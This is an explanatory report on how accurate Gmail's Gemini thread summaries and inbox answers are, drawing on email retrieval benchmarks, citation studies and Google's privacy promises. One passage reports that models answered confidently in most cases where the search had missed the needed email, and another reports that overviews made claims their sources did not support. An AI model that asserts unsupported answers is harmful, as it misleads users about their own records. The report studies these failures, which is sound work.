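Breaking the task into steps may also help. Olabisi and colleagues had models list a thread's topics, split them into single facts, put the facts in a logical order, and then write and score several candidate summaries. They measured accuracy by generating questions about each summary and checking whether its answers matched those in the original thread. On 250 Reddit threads, GPT-4's score rose from 36 with a simple instruction to 50 with the longer procedure. A second measure of accuracy hardly changed, so the gain is uncertain. The models were old by 2026, and the researchers left out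 email because its threads have fewer participants and simpler reply chains. Google hasn't disclosed whether Gmail uses one instruction or several steps.

### Why a wrong summary can read well

Readers can't judge a summary's accuracy by how well it is written. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with those of five recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included very long documents and sets of related documents, but no email. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it.

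The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than the GPT and Claude models' for coherence. Overall, the raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

These results don't mean that Gmail users should ignore Gemini's summaries, because they rarely have a carefully written human summary to use instead. They would otherwise read or skim the thread, and a hurried reader can also miss the new price.

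Liu and colleagues also found that the models followed the order of the source more closely than people did. In Ana's thread, a model would start with the 4,200-dollar estimate and work toward the current price. A person would more likely start with 4,550 dollars and mention the earlier figures only to explain the change. A short summary in date order might run out of room before the last few emails, which contain the current price and date.

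### What reviewers found

Reviewers have published little detailed testing of Gmail's thread summaries. For Tom's Guide's *I'm using Gemini now for my Gmail and there's one major discovery*, John Brandon tried them around May 2025, when the feature was still a "Summarize this email" button. The summaries included action steps, and Brandon found them accurate and helpful in every test and had to reread less of each thread. The review was harsh about Gemini's answers to questions about the wider mailbox, so its praise was specific to the summaries.

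But Brandon didn't report how many threads were in the test, how long they were or whether any contained a reversed decision. The review also doesn't describe checking the summaries against each message, and omissions are hard to notice without doing that. Android Authority's June report didn't assess whether the summaries were right.

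## How often are answers drawn from email correct?

Google doesn't appear to have published an accuracy figure for inbox questions. In the closest published test of a similar system, three recent models answered 90% to 93% of questions correctly. Those questions were easier than many that people ask Gmail, because each answer was in a single email and most of the mailboxes had only a few hundred emails.

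Most wrong answers happened because the search missed the needed email, not because the model misread it. The best-scoring model was right 98% of the time when it had that email and 23% when it didn't.

### What Google has disclosed

The figures Google gave reporters at the launch were about demand, so they don't show whether the answers are right. For example, Fortune (2026) reported a poll by Google Workspace and The Harris Poll in which 92% of office workers aged 22 to 39 wanted AI with personalization.

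Google relies heavily on evaluation sets to test its answers internally, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*, an interview with Barnes for Fortune. An evaluation set is a collection of test inputs, such as questions about a sample mailbox, with a way of judging the outputs. Engineers can run the same set before and after a change to see whether the answers improved.

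Barnes gave no scores in the interview and didn't describe the test questions or mailboxes. The interview is therefore evidence that Google measures accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate the answers are.

Barnes described the aim as keeping the text grounded, meaning that the source material supports each statement. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If Gemini answered the plumber question with "Mia Cole sent you a quote for the bathroom in May 2025", the tiling email would support every word, but Mia Cole isn't the plumber.

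Google's privacy rules probably make accuracy harder to measure on real mail. Oman Observer's *AI in gmail. Here’s what to know* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times review, reports that Google says people don't look at users' emails or questions. Google's staff therefore can't grade answers by reading ordinary customers' mailboxes, but they can use invented mailboxes or those of people who agree to take part.

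They can also count the feedback users send about an AI Overview. But feedback probably misses many errors, because someone who has forgotten the plumber's name may not notice that Gmail has given them the wrong one.

### What reviewers found

The New York Times writer liked asking questions about the inbox. The review in the Oman Observer gives two sample questions, one about the name of a job recruiter and one about the plumber who fixed a toilet the year before. The writer expected the feature to help people with bloated inboxes most, since a search for "plumber" could bring up many irrelevant emails.

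The review doesn't report how many questions the writer asked or how many answers were right. It has more detail on AI Inbox, which reminded the writer to reply to a preschool and fill in a pediatrician's questionnaire. Both were real tasks, but AI Inbox picked them out without the user asking a question, so they are little evidence of how often Gmail answers questions correctly.

John Brandon harshly criticized Gemini's answers about the wider mailbox in Tom's Guide around May 2025, months before people could ask questions in the search bar, so his criticism may no longer apply.

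Even a careful reviewer would need to ask many questions to measure accuracy. A system that is wrong a quarter of the time would still answer ten out of ten questions correctly in about one of every 18 such tests. To rule out an error rate of 7% with the usual 95% confidence, the reviewer would need 42 right answers in a row.

Android Authority expected fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) in Gmail than in Google's web search, because the answers draw only on mail the user has received. This is reasonable for errors caused by bad sources, since a mailbox is less likely than the web to contain joke posts or strangers' bad advice. But Gemini can still pick the wrong email or misread the right one, and the published tests suggest that these errors are common enough to matter.

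### A test built from Enron's emails

Ryan and colleagues used language models to write all 528,304 questions in their Enron test. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, read one email at a time and drafted a question about it. Each draft then had to pass four checks:

- Given ten similar emails, a model could pick out the one that answered the question.
- Two different models gave the same answer after reading the email.
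- Neither model could give that answer without the email.
- A model judged the question to be of high quality, using rules based on the researchers' own ratings.

If a draft failed a check, a model rewrote it and the checks began again. Writing one question took 10 to 50 model calls.

The second check probably makes the test easier than real life. Two models may answer a question differently because the email is hard to understand, and such questions never reached the test in their original form. The test is also somewhat circular, because Llama's answer became the official right answer and the same model was later tested.

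The first check helps explain why so many of the questions contain names, which suit BM25. When a question was too vague, a model used the ten similar emails to rewrite it so that it fit only the correct email. In the homeowner's mailbox, "Who quoted for the pipework?" might become "How much did Reyes quote Ana for moving the shower?"

In the main test, each system searched all 103,638 emails and passed the top five to a model. Another model compared the answers with the official ones. In a check of 200 answers, its verdicts closely matched those of human graders.

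| Search method | Needed email in top five | Llama 3.1 8B right | Llama 3.1 70B right | GPT-4o right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87.5% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 81.2% |
| ColBERTv2 | 54.1% | 65.8% | 74.6% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o with BM25 search scored highest, at 81.2%. The smallest model scored 9 points lower with the same search. When the models first rewrote the question as a search query, GPT-4o did no better, at 81.1%, and the small Llama model's score fell to 66.1%.

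These models were already old by the end of 2026. The scores are most useful as a baseline for newer models.

### Newer models on the same emails

Chen and colleagues gave three recent models 400 of the Enron questions. The individual mailboxes they searched held between 41 and 1,023 emails, with a median of 273. Each model again received the top five.

With SPLADE, the best of the three search methods, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra answered 92.8% of questions correctly. The smaller gpt-5.4-mini scored 91.2%, and Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 90.2%.

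Some of the improvement over GPT-4o's 81.2% comes from an easier search rather than better models, because the later test involved searching a few hundred emails instead of 100,000. BM25 put the needed email in its top five for 92.8% of the later test's questions, compared with 87.5% in the earlier test. The two tests also used different selections of questions.

The scores for gpt-5.6-terra varied with the kind of question:

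| What the question required | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A cause or reason | 61 | 98.4% |
| Linking one fact to another | 74 | 95.9% |
| A time or date | 57 | 94.7% |
| Extracting a detail | 126 | 92.1% |
| A comparison | 37 | 91.9% |
| Aggregation, such as counting or listing | 45 | 80.0% |

Aggregation questions had the worst results, with nine of 45 answers wrong. The sample is small, so the true error rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Each of these questions could be answered from a single email, so accuracy is probably lower for requests that draw on several, such as a list of a supplier's outstanding invoices.

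The model correctly answered 98 of 100 questions that referred to an earlier message in a thread, compared with 93 of 100 simple questions. One likely reason is that replies often quote earlier messages, so the model could read them in the email it had.

### Search errors and reading errors

A system like this can fail in two places. The search can miss the needed email, or the model can misread it. The overall accuracy depends on both:

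accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × g

Here r is the share of questions for which the search finds the needed email, a is the model's accuracy when it has that email, and g is its accuracy when it doesn't.

In the test by Ryan and colleagues, BM25 found the needed email for 87.5% of questions (r = 0.875), and GPT-4o answered 81.2% of all questions correctly. If GPT-4o was always wrong without the needed email (g = 0), it was right about 93% of the time with it (a = 0.812 ÷ 0.875). This is the highest possible value of a, because any correct answers without the email would leave fewer correct answers with it.

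There were clearly many such answers. ColBERTv2 found the needed email for only 54.1% of questions, but GPT-4o still answered 74.9% correctly. It must therefore have answered at least 20.8% of all the questions without the email they were written from. If a and g were the same with both search methods, the two results can be solved as a pair of equations:

0.875a + 0.125g = 0.812

0.541a + 0.459g = 0.749

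The solution is a ≈ 84% and g ≈ 65%. These estimates are rough because the emails one method misses may be harder to replace than those the other misses. GPT-4o's accuracy with the needed email was therefore probably between 84% and 93%.

A g of 65% looks surprisingly high, given that models scored below 5% on these questions when given no emails. Other emails probably contained the same facts. If the search misses the plumber's estimate but finds a later reply that quotes it, the model can still give the right price.

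A simulation by the same researchers supports this explanation. They gave Llama 3.1 70B either the right email or a random one, and its accuracy rose by nearly 0.6 points for each extra point of recall. At that rate, changing from BM25 to ColBERTv2 should have lowered accuracy by about 20 points. It fell by only 2.5, so the emails that ColBERTv2 returned must have been much more useful than random ones.

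For gpt-5.6-terra with SPLADE, the published results of Chen and colleagues are detailed enough to work out the split without these assumptions:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search found the needed email | 365 | 9 |
| Search missed it | 6 | 20 |

The model answered 365 of 374 questions correctly (97.6%) when the search had found the needed email, and 6 of 26 when it hadn't. Search failures accounted for 20 of the 29 wrong answers. A perfect search would have raised the overall score from 92.8% to about 97.6%, compared with 95% if the model had instead read every email perfectly.

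This suggests that a better search might reduce Gmail's errors more than a better Gemini model would. It also makes the lack of recall figures from Google more important, because Gmail's accuracy depends heavily on a search that nobody outside the company has measured.

Users may have trouble noticing when the search has failed. Across the original and reworded questions, Chen and colleagues examined 237 failures in which the model never received the needed email. The model answered confidently in 176 of them (74%), reported that the information was missing in 55, and hedged in 6.

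The researchers also sorted 118 wrong answers the model gave despite having the right email. Claude Opus 5 labeled them, and one researcher then reviewed every label and changed 23.

| Type of error | Answers |
|---|---|
| A wrong value, or a real fact attached to the wrong person or event | 54 |
| An answer taken from one of the other four emails | 24 |
| An incomplete answer | 13 |
| The wrong kind of answer, such as a name instead of a time | 4 |
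| A false report that the emails didn't contain the answer | 2 |
| A faulty official answer or an overly strict grader | 21 |

Many of the 118 answers are repeats, because when the model misread a question in its original wording, it usually got the reworded versions wrong too. The last row means the model's true accuracy was probably a little higher than its score.

The most common type of error is also one of the hardest for a user to spot. If Gemini reported that Ben had accepted the plumber's new price when Ana had, a user who checked the thread would still find Ben's name and the price there.

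### How wording changes the result

Chen and colleagues designed their test mainly to find out whether a question's wording matters. A language model rewrote each question in ten styles, and a program based on grammatical rules turned it into four varieties of English. Automatic checks then rejected any version that no longer asked for the same information. Two researchers also read a sample of 120 versions and agreed in every case on whether the meaning had stayed the same.

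The table shows how much the accuracy of gpt-5.6-terra changed with each search method. BGE-M3 is a method that compares embeddings.

| Style of question | BM25 | BGE-M3 | SPLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| Emotional | −2.0 | −2.8 | +0.5 |
| Ungrammatical | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Indirect | −2.3 | −3.8 | −3.2 |
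| Padded with chatter | −26.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 |

The changes are in percentage points, and those of about 1 point could easily be chance.

Padding had by far the largest effect, but only with BM25. All three models lost 25 to 27 points there, so a stronger model couldn't make up for a failed search. Making the questions concise hardly lowered scores with any method.

An indirect version of the plumber question might be "I can't remember who priced the bathroom job last year". When questions were indirect, searches with SPLADE found the needed email slightly less often, but the accuracy of the answers fell by more. In one example, the right email was the top result for every wording, and the model still answered the indirect version incorrectly.

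The varieties of English reduced gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy by 2.6 to 3.9 points, and Indian English reduced it most. The program applied as many features of each variety as it could, so the sentences contained more of them than most people's writing does. The researchers describe the results as a deliberate worst case. Even so, some of Gmail's users may get slightly worse answers because of the English they speak.

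### Questions that need the whole mailbox

In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 206 office tasks and found much lower scores. The Microsoft researchers invented a mailbox of 65 messages for an Enron executive, along with a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could choose and use tools step by step, for example to search messages or create folders.

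The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls ran without failure. A tool call can run without failure and still fetch the wrong emails or miss some of the right ones. Likewise, a Gmail search that runs and produces an AI Overview is no evidence that the answer is right.

Many of the tasks required actions that Gmail's AI Overviews don't take, such as moving messages or scheduling meetings. The 39 tasks about reading messages are the most similar to questions about an inbox.

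| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | 39 | 35.9% | 38.5% | 23.1% |
| Folders | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Filters | 10 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Writing messages | 15 | 73.3% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| All tasks | 206 | 33.5% | 28.2% | 20.9% |

The eight models scored between 23.1% and 38.5% on reading messages, so their results were low even without the tasks that required actions. They often did better at organizing folders than at answering questions about messages, although the researchers warn that their categories don't divide neatly into reading and acting.

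Some of the reading tasks were much harder than finding a plumber's name. In one, the model had to list the senders with more than 50% of their emails unread, with the percentage for each, in descending order. This requires counting every sender's total and unread emails across the whole inbox, then calculating and sorting the percentages, so missing one email can make the answer wrong.

Faulty grading also lowered some scores. For the task about unread emails, the automatic check looked for a string of programming symbols meant to stand for any percentage. No normal answer would contain that string, so even a correct one would have failed. Claude's answer was wrong anyway, according to a separate grading model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but didn't regrade the answers, so its effect on the overall scores is unknown.

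Some other failures wouldn't happen in Gmail. GPT-5 failed 71 tasks without using any tools, but Gmail always searches the mailbox before Gemini answers. In another 30 tasks, the instructions named a user other than the mailbox's owner.

EmailBench is therefore a poor guide to how often Gmail finds a check-in code or a tracking number. It is more relevant to Google's suggestion of asking for outstanding invoices from emails with vendors, which also requires going through many messages. The agents could keep searching until they had seen all 65 messages. Gmail may do worse on such questions if it passes only the top few emails to its model, because the model can't count emails it doesn't receive.

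### How Gmail differs from the tests

None of the three studies tested a Gemini model. This may not matter much for simple questions, because the three recent models that Chen and colleagues tested scored within 3 points of one another, so Gemini probably reads a single email about as well as they do. Gmail's search could affect accuracy more, and it could be better or worse than SPLADE.

A Gmail mailbox is also likely to be much larger than the ones in that test. Someone who has used Gmail for 15 years may have tens of thousands of emails, including some from several different plumbers. BM25's recall was only about 5 points lower across 103,638 emails than in the individual mailboxes, which suggests that size alone doesn't necessarily make results much worse. But those questions contained many names, and when there is no name to search for, a larger mailbox gives the search more chances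 to pick the wrong email.

The Enron emails date from around 2000 and come from one company. In many of them, colleagues discuss contracts, meetings and energy prices. But many of the questions that Google suggests are about emails that companies send automatically, such as flight confirmations, rental codes and delivery notices.

Ryan and colleagues removed much of the automated mail from their collection. They began with 517,401 emails and kept about a fifth. They removed more than half of the original emails for being identical or nearly identical to others, such as a daily report with new figures. Their filters also removed automated logs.

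Automated mail could make Gmail's task easier or harder. A delivery notice usually labels the tracking number clearly, so Gemini should have little trouble reading it. But a frequent shopper may have 50 notices from the same store that differ only in the date, item and tracking number, and the search has to find the one for the laptop. The Enron test contains few such cases because the researchers removed most near-duplicate emails.

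The questions differ too. A model wrote each question in the Enron test with the email as input, whereas Gmail users often ask because they can't remember the details.

Every Enron question also has an answer somewhere in the collection, so the test can't measure how often a system correctly says that an email doesn't exist. A Gmail user might, for example, ask whether a customer has replied when no reply has arrived. Chen and colleagues found 176 confident answers after failed searches, which suggests that such questions could be a serious weakness.

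The tests also don't check whether an answer is still current. Each official answer comes from one email, even if a later email changed the facts. Suppose a test question came from the email in which Reyes accepted 3,900 dollars for the pipework. A system that answered "3,900 dollars" would get full marks, but Ana would now owe 4,550 dollars.

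## What can a user check through the citations?

A user can check a single fact, such as a plumber's price, in a few seconds by opening the cited email. But the citation doesn't show whether Gmail missed another email, so it is little help in checking that a list is complete or that an answer of "no" is correct.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Gmail's own citations. The closest evidence is a 2026 analysis of Google's AI Overviews in web search, in which more than half of the correct answers contained something the linked pages didn't support.

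### What a citation opens

Android Authority reported at the launch that the links come at the end of the AI Overview and that clicking one opens the source email. 9to5Google described them as citations to past threads. Both can be right, because Gmail normally shows an email with the rest of its thread.

Lichtenberg reports in Fortune that Blake Barnes of Gmail called the citations exact and said they let users verify the original source. Google's help page for inbox questions doesn't mention citations, so it is unclear how closely each link matches a particular sentence. This matters most in long threads. If an answer gives a price and the link opens a thread of 40 messages, the user may still have to find the one that states the price.

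### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers use two measures to judge citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.

Suppose Ana asks Gmail about the plumber's quote and gets an answer with four statements and three citations:

| Statement | Cited email | Does it support the statement? |
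|---|---|---|
| Reyes Plumbing first quoted 4,200 dollars. | Reyes, 12 May | Yes |
| Moving the shower added 650 dollars. | Reyes, 22 May | Yes |
| The start date was 16 June. | Mia Cole's tiling quote | No |
| The price included the taps. | None | No |

Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Only two of the four statements are supported by their citations, so recall is 50%. The start date is correct, but Reyes gave it in a different email. The statement about the taps is false, because Ana had offered to buy them.

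A system can improve one measure while worsening the other. If Gemini had cited only the email of 12 May, precision would have been 100% and recall 25%. If it had cited every email in the thread for every statement, recall would have risen, but precision would have fallen and Ana would have had much more to read.

Neither measure shows whether an answer is still true. An answer that gave the outdated price of 3,900 dollars and linked to the plumber's email of 14 May would score 100% on both.

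When all the links are at the end, the user has to search every cited email for each statement, which is slower. However, a link that opens the whole thread can make up for a poor citation. If Ana opened the email of 22 May to check the 650 dollars, she could scroll down to the correct start date and up to her own offer to buy the taps.

### The Oumi analysis of web search

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test the AI Overviews in Google's web search. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI built to test AI models. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times's 2026 article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3.

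Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how a program searched Google for each question, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and collected the passages the overview linked to. GPT-5 then compared the answer with the official answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of the verdicts.

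Oumi checked support for only some of the searches because it left out any AI Overview with a link that didn't lead to a specific passage it could find.

| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% | 4,326 each time |
| Correct and fully supported | Not reported | 39% | 1,609 |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | Not reported | 52% | 1,609 |
| Correct and fully supported, same questions | 52% | 38% | 158 |
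| Correct, with an unsupported claim, same questions | 37% | 56% | 158 |

Answers became more accurate with Gemini 3, but their links supported them less often. The newspaper reported the figures of 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, whereas Webb gives them as shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers only, the figures would be about 42% and 60%. The comparison covers 158 questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

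Across the 1,609 searches, the linked passages supported 67% of 4,876 claims. This figure in effect measures citation recall, but Oumi didn't report citation precision.

Many of the unsupported claims may have been true. GPT-5 graded only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked the whole AI Overview. An overview could therefore give the right year and add a detail that none of the links contained.

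Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to Webb, Google prefers a fact-checked set with about a quarter as many questions, but Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. Errors in the official answers also have little effect on the findings about whether the linked pages support the claims, because HallOumi++ compared each claim with the linked passages.

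The objection about unrealistic questions is stronger. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery avoided this problem in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) by using searches that were trending in the US in March and April. They checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews and found that 11.0% lacked support, compared with Oumi's 33%. One likely reason for the difference is that they compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, so a fact from elsewhere on a page would pass their check but fail Oumi's.

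Even so, only 41.9% of the AI Overviews had support for every claim. These AI Overviews contained about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's test, so they had more chances to include an unsupported one.

The 11.0% figure is probably too high because Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media posts or videos, and some weather pages had changed by the time they read them. If all the doubtful claims in AI Overviews that cited social media were sound, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

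### What carries over to email

A link next to an answer in Gmail doesn't guarantee that the source contains everything in the answer. Gemini writes the AI Overviews in both Gmail and Search, and it could add an unsupported detail to a summary of emails, as it does with web pages. The Oumi results also suggest that a newer model may give more correct answers without giving better citations.

An unsupported statement is probably more worrying in Gmail than on the web, where Gemini may be adding a true fact that it learned in training. The Miami Herald reports that in Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when working without search, so its memory for public facts is fairly good. But it has almost no memory of a private mailbox. If none of Ana's emails mentions a two-year guarantee, a guarantee in the answer is most likely a guess.

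The quality of the sources is less of a problem in email than on the web. When Oumi searched for the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook page without the date, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. The best source for a plumber's price is the plumber's own email, unless someone sent it to deceive the user.

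Emails also don't change after they arrive, so a user who opens one sees the same text Gmail had. Ana took part in the conversation, so she may notice at once that an answer has the wrong person or job. But she can't compare her mailbox with other websites. If she has deleted the email that changed the price, she may have to ask Reyes.

### What citations can't show

Citations link to the emails that Gemini used. If the search missed an email, the citations won't include it, and the answer may give no sign that it's missing.

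Suppose the supplier in Google's example of paid and outstanding invoices has sent eight invoices, each in its own email. If the search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. It has a 38% chance of missing exactly one and a 19% chance of missing two or more.

If an inbox contains eight invoices and Gmail finds only seven, Gemini can list those seven correctly and link each one to the right email. Citation precision and recall would both be 100%. The user could open every link, find no mistakes and still fail to pay the eighth invoice because the answer doesn't mention it.

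If five of the invoices have been paid and each payment has its own confirmation email, Gmail needs to find 13 emails, and the chance of finding them all falls to about 25%. Even without the confirmations, the search would need to find each invoice 99.4% of the time to have a 95% chance of finding all eight.

Invoices from one supplier often look alike, so a search that finds one will probably find most of the others. Because real searches don't miss emails independently, a complete list would be more likely than 43%, but the user still couldn't tell from the citations whether the list was complete.

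### Which answers a citation can settle

How much a user needs to check depends on the question:

| Type of answer | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact | The check-in code for a rental | The cited email |
| The latest version of a fact | The time of a flight | The cited email and later mail about the flight |
| A complete list | Outstanding invoices | An ordinary search for the supplier |
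| "No" | Whether a customer has replied | An ordinary search for the customer |

For a single fact, the user should check that the cited email contains the answer and is about the right thing. A check-in code could be real but belong to last year's rental.

If the fact could have changed, the user can start by reading to the end of the thread. But an airline, for example, may send a new flight time as a separate email, so the user can also search for the airline's name and look at its most recent messages.

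For a list of invoices, a search with "from:" and the supplier's address shows everything from that sender, without Gemini choosing which emails matter. Some suppliers send invoices through a billing company, so the user may also need to search for the supplier's name. The user then has to read the results.

A "yes" is much easier to check than a "no". If Gmail answers that a customer has replied, the link should open the reply. If it answers that the customer hasn't replied, it has no reply to link to, but the search may have missed one.

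Google's web search has made this kind of mistake even when it linked to the right source. The Miami Herald reports that an AI Overview, asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, answered that there was no record of his induction. The overview linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which listed him.

### How often people open the sources

Google hasn't published figures on how often Gmail users open citations, but people rarely open them in web search. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. The researchers counted only the first three links, so the true figure was probably a little higher.

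*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,065 people in early 2026 that hid AI Overviews from some of them. Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside AI Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That figure is a share of clicks, not searches, and many searches ended without any click.

Searching a newspaper's archive is more like searching a mailbox, since both searches cover a single closed collection. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in autumn 2024. Some of them saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles, and they opened a cited article after about 14% of searches. Many who did so probably wanted to read the news rather than check the answer. Gmail users may likewise open a cited email from a plumber to reply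 to it.

People seem to check more often in experiments, but not consistently. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42%) checked at least one during the session. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students' click rate was only about 12% for ChatGPT, the chatbot whose references they used most.

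Gmail users may check more, because a wrong answer about their own invoices could cost them money. But in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people don't necessarily check the answers that most need it. They gave 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six questions wrong. Some participants always checked and others never did, depending mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Someone who habitually trusts Gmail may therefore accept a list of unpaid invoices as readily as a check-in code.

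## What happens to the emails Gemini reads, and can a user refuse?

Google says it doesn't train Gemini on personal emails and that Gemini keeps nothing from an inbox after finishing a task. Businesses and schools have the training promise in their contracts, but people with personal accounts mostly have to trust Google.

Users can refuse by turning off a setting that is on by default in most countries. AI Overviews have no switch of their own, so turning off this setting removes other features too. In July 2026 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit over the default without deciding whether it was legal, and the plaintiffs have since filed a new version.

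### Processing, storing and training

Google could process an email, store it or train a model on it, and public arguments about AI in Gmail often confuse the three.

Processing an email means software reads it to do something for the user, such as filtering spam. When Ana asks who quoted for the bathroom, Gmail searches her mailbox and passes the email from Reyes Plumbing to Gemini. The email is in Gemini's context window while Gemini writes the answer, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model writes.

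Gmail already stores the plumber's email until Ana deletes it. The open question is whether Google also stores her question, Gemini's answer or a second copy of the email.

Training on the email would adjust Gemini's parameters. The plumber's price could then affect what Gemini writes for other people, and in the worst case Gemini might repeat it to a stranger. Deleting the email wouldn't remove what Gemini had learned from it.

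The Oman Observer review explains that Gemini needs access to the whole inbox for the new features to work. This requirement concerns processing, and doesn't mean that Google trains Gemini on the inbox or even that Gemini receives all of it.

### Google's promises

Two of Google's main promises are that it doesn't train its foundational models, including Gemini, on personal emails and that Gemini in Gmail doesn't keep a user's data after completing a request. Google made both in an April 2026 post, *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private*. Its help page *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* adds promises about prompts and advertising.

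| Promise | Personal accounts | Work and school accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No training of Gemini on emails | Public statement, with an exception for Personal Intelligence | Contract |
| No data kept after the task | Public statement | Administrators decide how long to keep side-panel conversations |
| No storing of prompts or answers without permission | Public statement to subscribers | Administrators decide, as above |
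| No use of emails for advertising | Public statement | Public statement |
| Isolated processing | Public statement | Public statement, with outside audits of security |

The training promise covers generative models such as Gemini, but Google does use people's mail to improve Gmail in other ways. According to its help page on smart features, Google may use a person's data to improve these features while they are on. One example on the page is Smart Compose, which suggests text as the user types and which Google developed using aggregated Gmail data. What Google learns this way may persist after the user turns the features off or deletes the emails.

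AI Overviews depend on smart features, so Google may use mail to improve them too, for example by measuring which summaries people collapse. But Google has promised paying subscribers that it won't use their content to train or improve Gemini or any other generative model. It hasn't explained exactly which improvements to AI Overviews both statements allow.

Blake Barnes of Gmail explained the promise about retention by saying that when the user is done, Gemini "leaves the room" and all its information about the inbox "evaporates", as quoted in eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail*. This fairly describes a language model, which retains nothing from its context window unless other software saves the text and supplies it again. It describes Gmail as a whole less accurately, because Gmail still has the emails, the search index and, on business accounts, the embeddings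 when the user asks the next question.

In the same April post, Google wrote that Gemini processes only what the user asks for. That description fits inbox questions better than thread summaries, because Gmail shows some unrequested summaries when a user opens a thread.

A question to Gemini can itself reveal private information, as when someone asks for the date of their next fertility clinic appointment. For people with Google AI plans, Google promises that Gemini in Gmail doesn't store prompts or answers without permission. Google doesn't define permission there or say whether the promise also covers Gmail's ordinary list of recent searches, which could include a question typed into the search bar. People who join Google's program for testing experimental features have a separate privacy notice.

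Work and school accounts follow different rules, which Google describes in a privacy guide updated in October 2026. Gemini's side panel keeps a history of conversations so that employees can return to them. Administrators can have Google delete inactive conversations after a set period, such as three months or three years, or keep them indefinitely. Other employees can't see these conversations, but administrators have logs of how people use Gemini in Gmail. The guide doesn't mention questions typed into the search bar, so those may be kept too.

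Google can also receive the text of an email through feedback. When someone with a work account rates a Gemini answer, the form can send Google the prompt, the answer and the emails used to produce it, unless the user unticks the boxes for sharing them. Google may keep the feedback for up to 18 months. It uses feedback to fix bugs and improve its products, but not to train the generative models behind these services.

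Google promises not to collect, scan or use the content of Gmail and its other Workspace apps for advertising. Free Gmail accounts show ads, but under this promise Google can't use the user's emails to choose them. For example, Ana's emails to her plumber about taps shouldn't lead to her seeing ads for taps.

Google has disclosed least about how it isolates the processing. At the January launch, BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI* reported that Gemini 3 would handle Gmail requests in an isolated, secure privacy architecture. In April, Google said the access was for "isolated tasks". For work accounts, it also says that one user's session can't leak into another's and that queries stay within Google's internal environment. None of this means the processing happens on the user's device. Outsiders can't check how well Google separates tasks, and Google doesn't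 appear to have published a technical description of the isolation for personal accounts.

### What contracts and audits add

Google's agreement with business and school customers includes a "Training Restriction" section in the Google Workspace Service Specific Terms. In it, Google commits not to train or fine-tune the generative models behind its Workspace AI services on customer data without the customer's prior permission or instruction. If Google broke this commitment, a company could claim breach of contract.

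Permission matters here because the customer is the organization. Employees are not party to the contract, so an employee who objects to their employer's decision would have to take it up with the employer.

A homeowner with a personal account has to rely on Google's privacy policy, help pages and blog posts. These offer some protection, because US consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, and a false promise about training could be expensive. Google would also risk its users' trust, which Barnes told Lichtenberg "can be lost very quickly". But a personal user has no negotiated clause, and Google can rewrite a help page whenever it likes.

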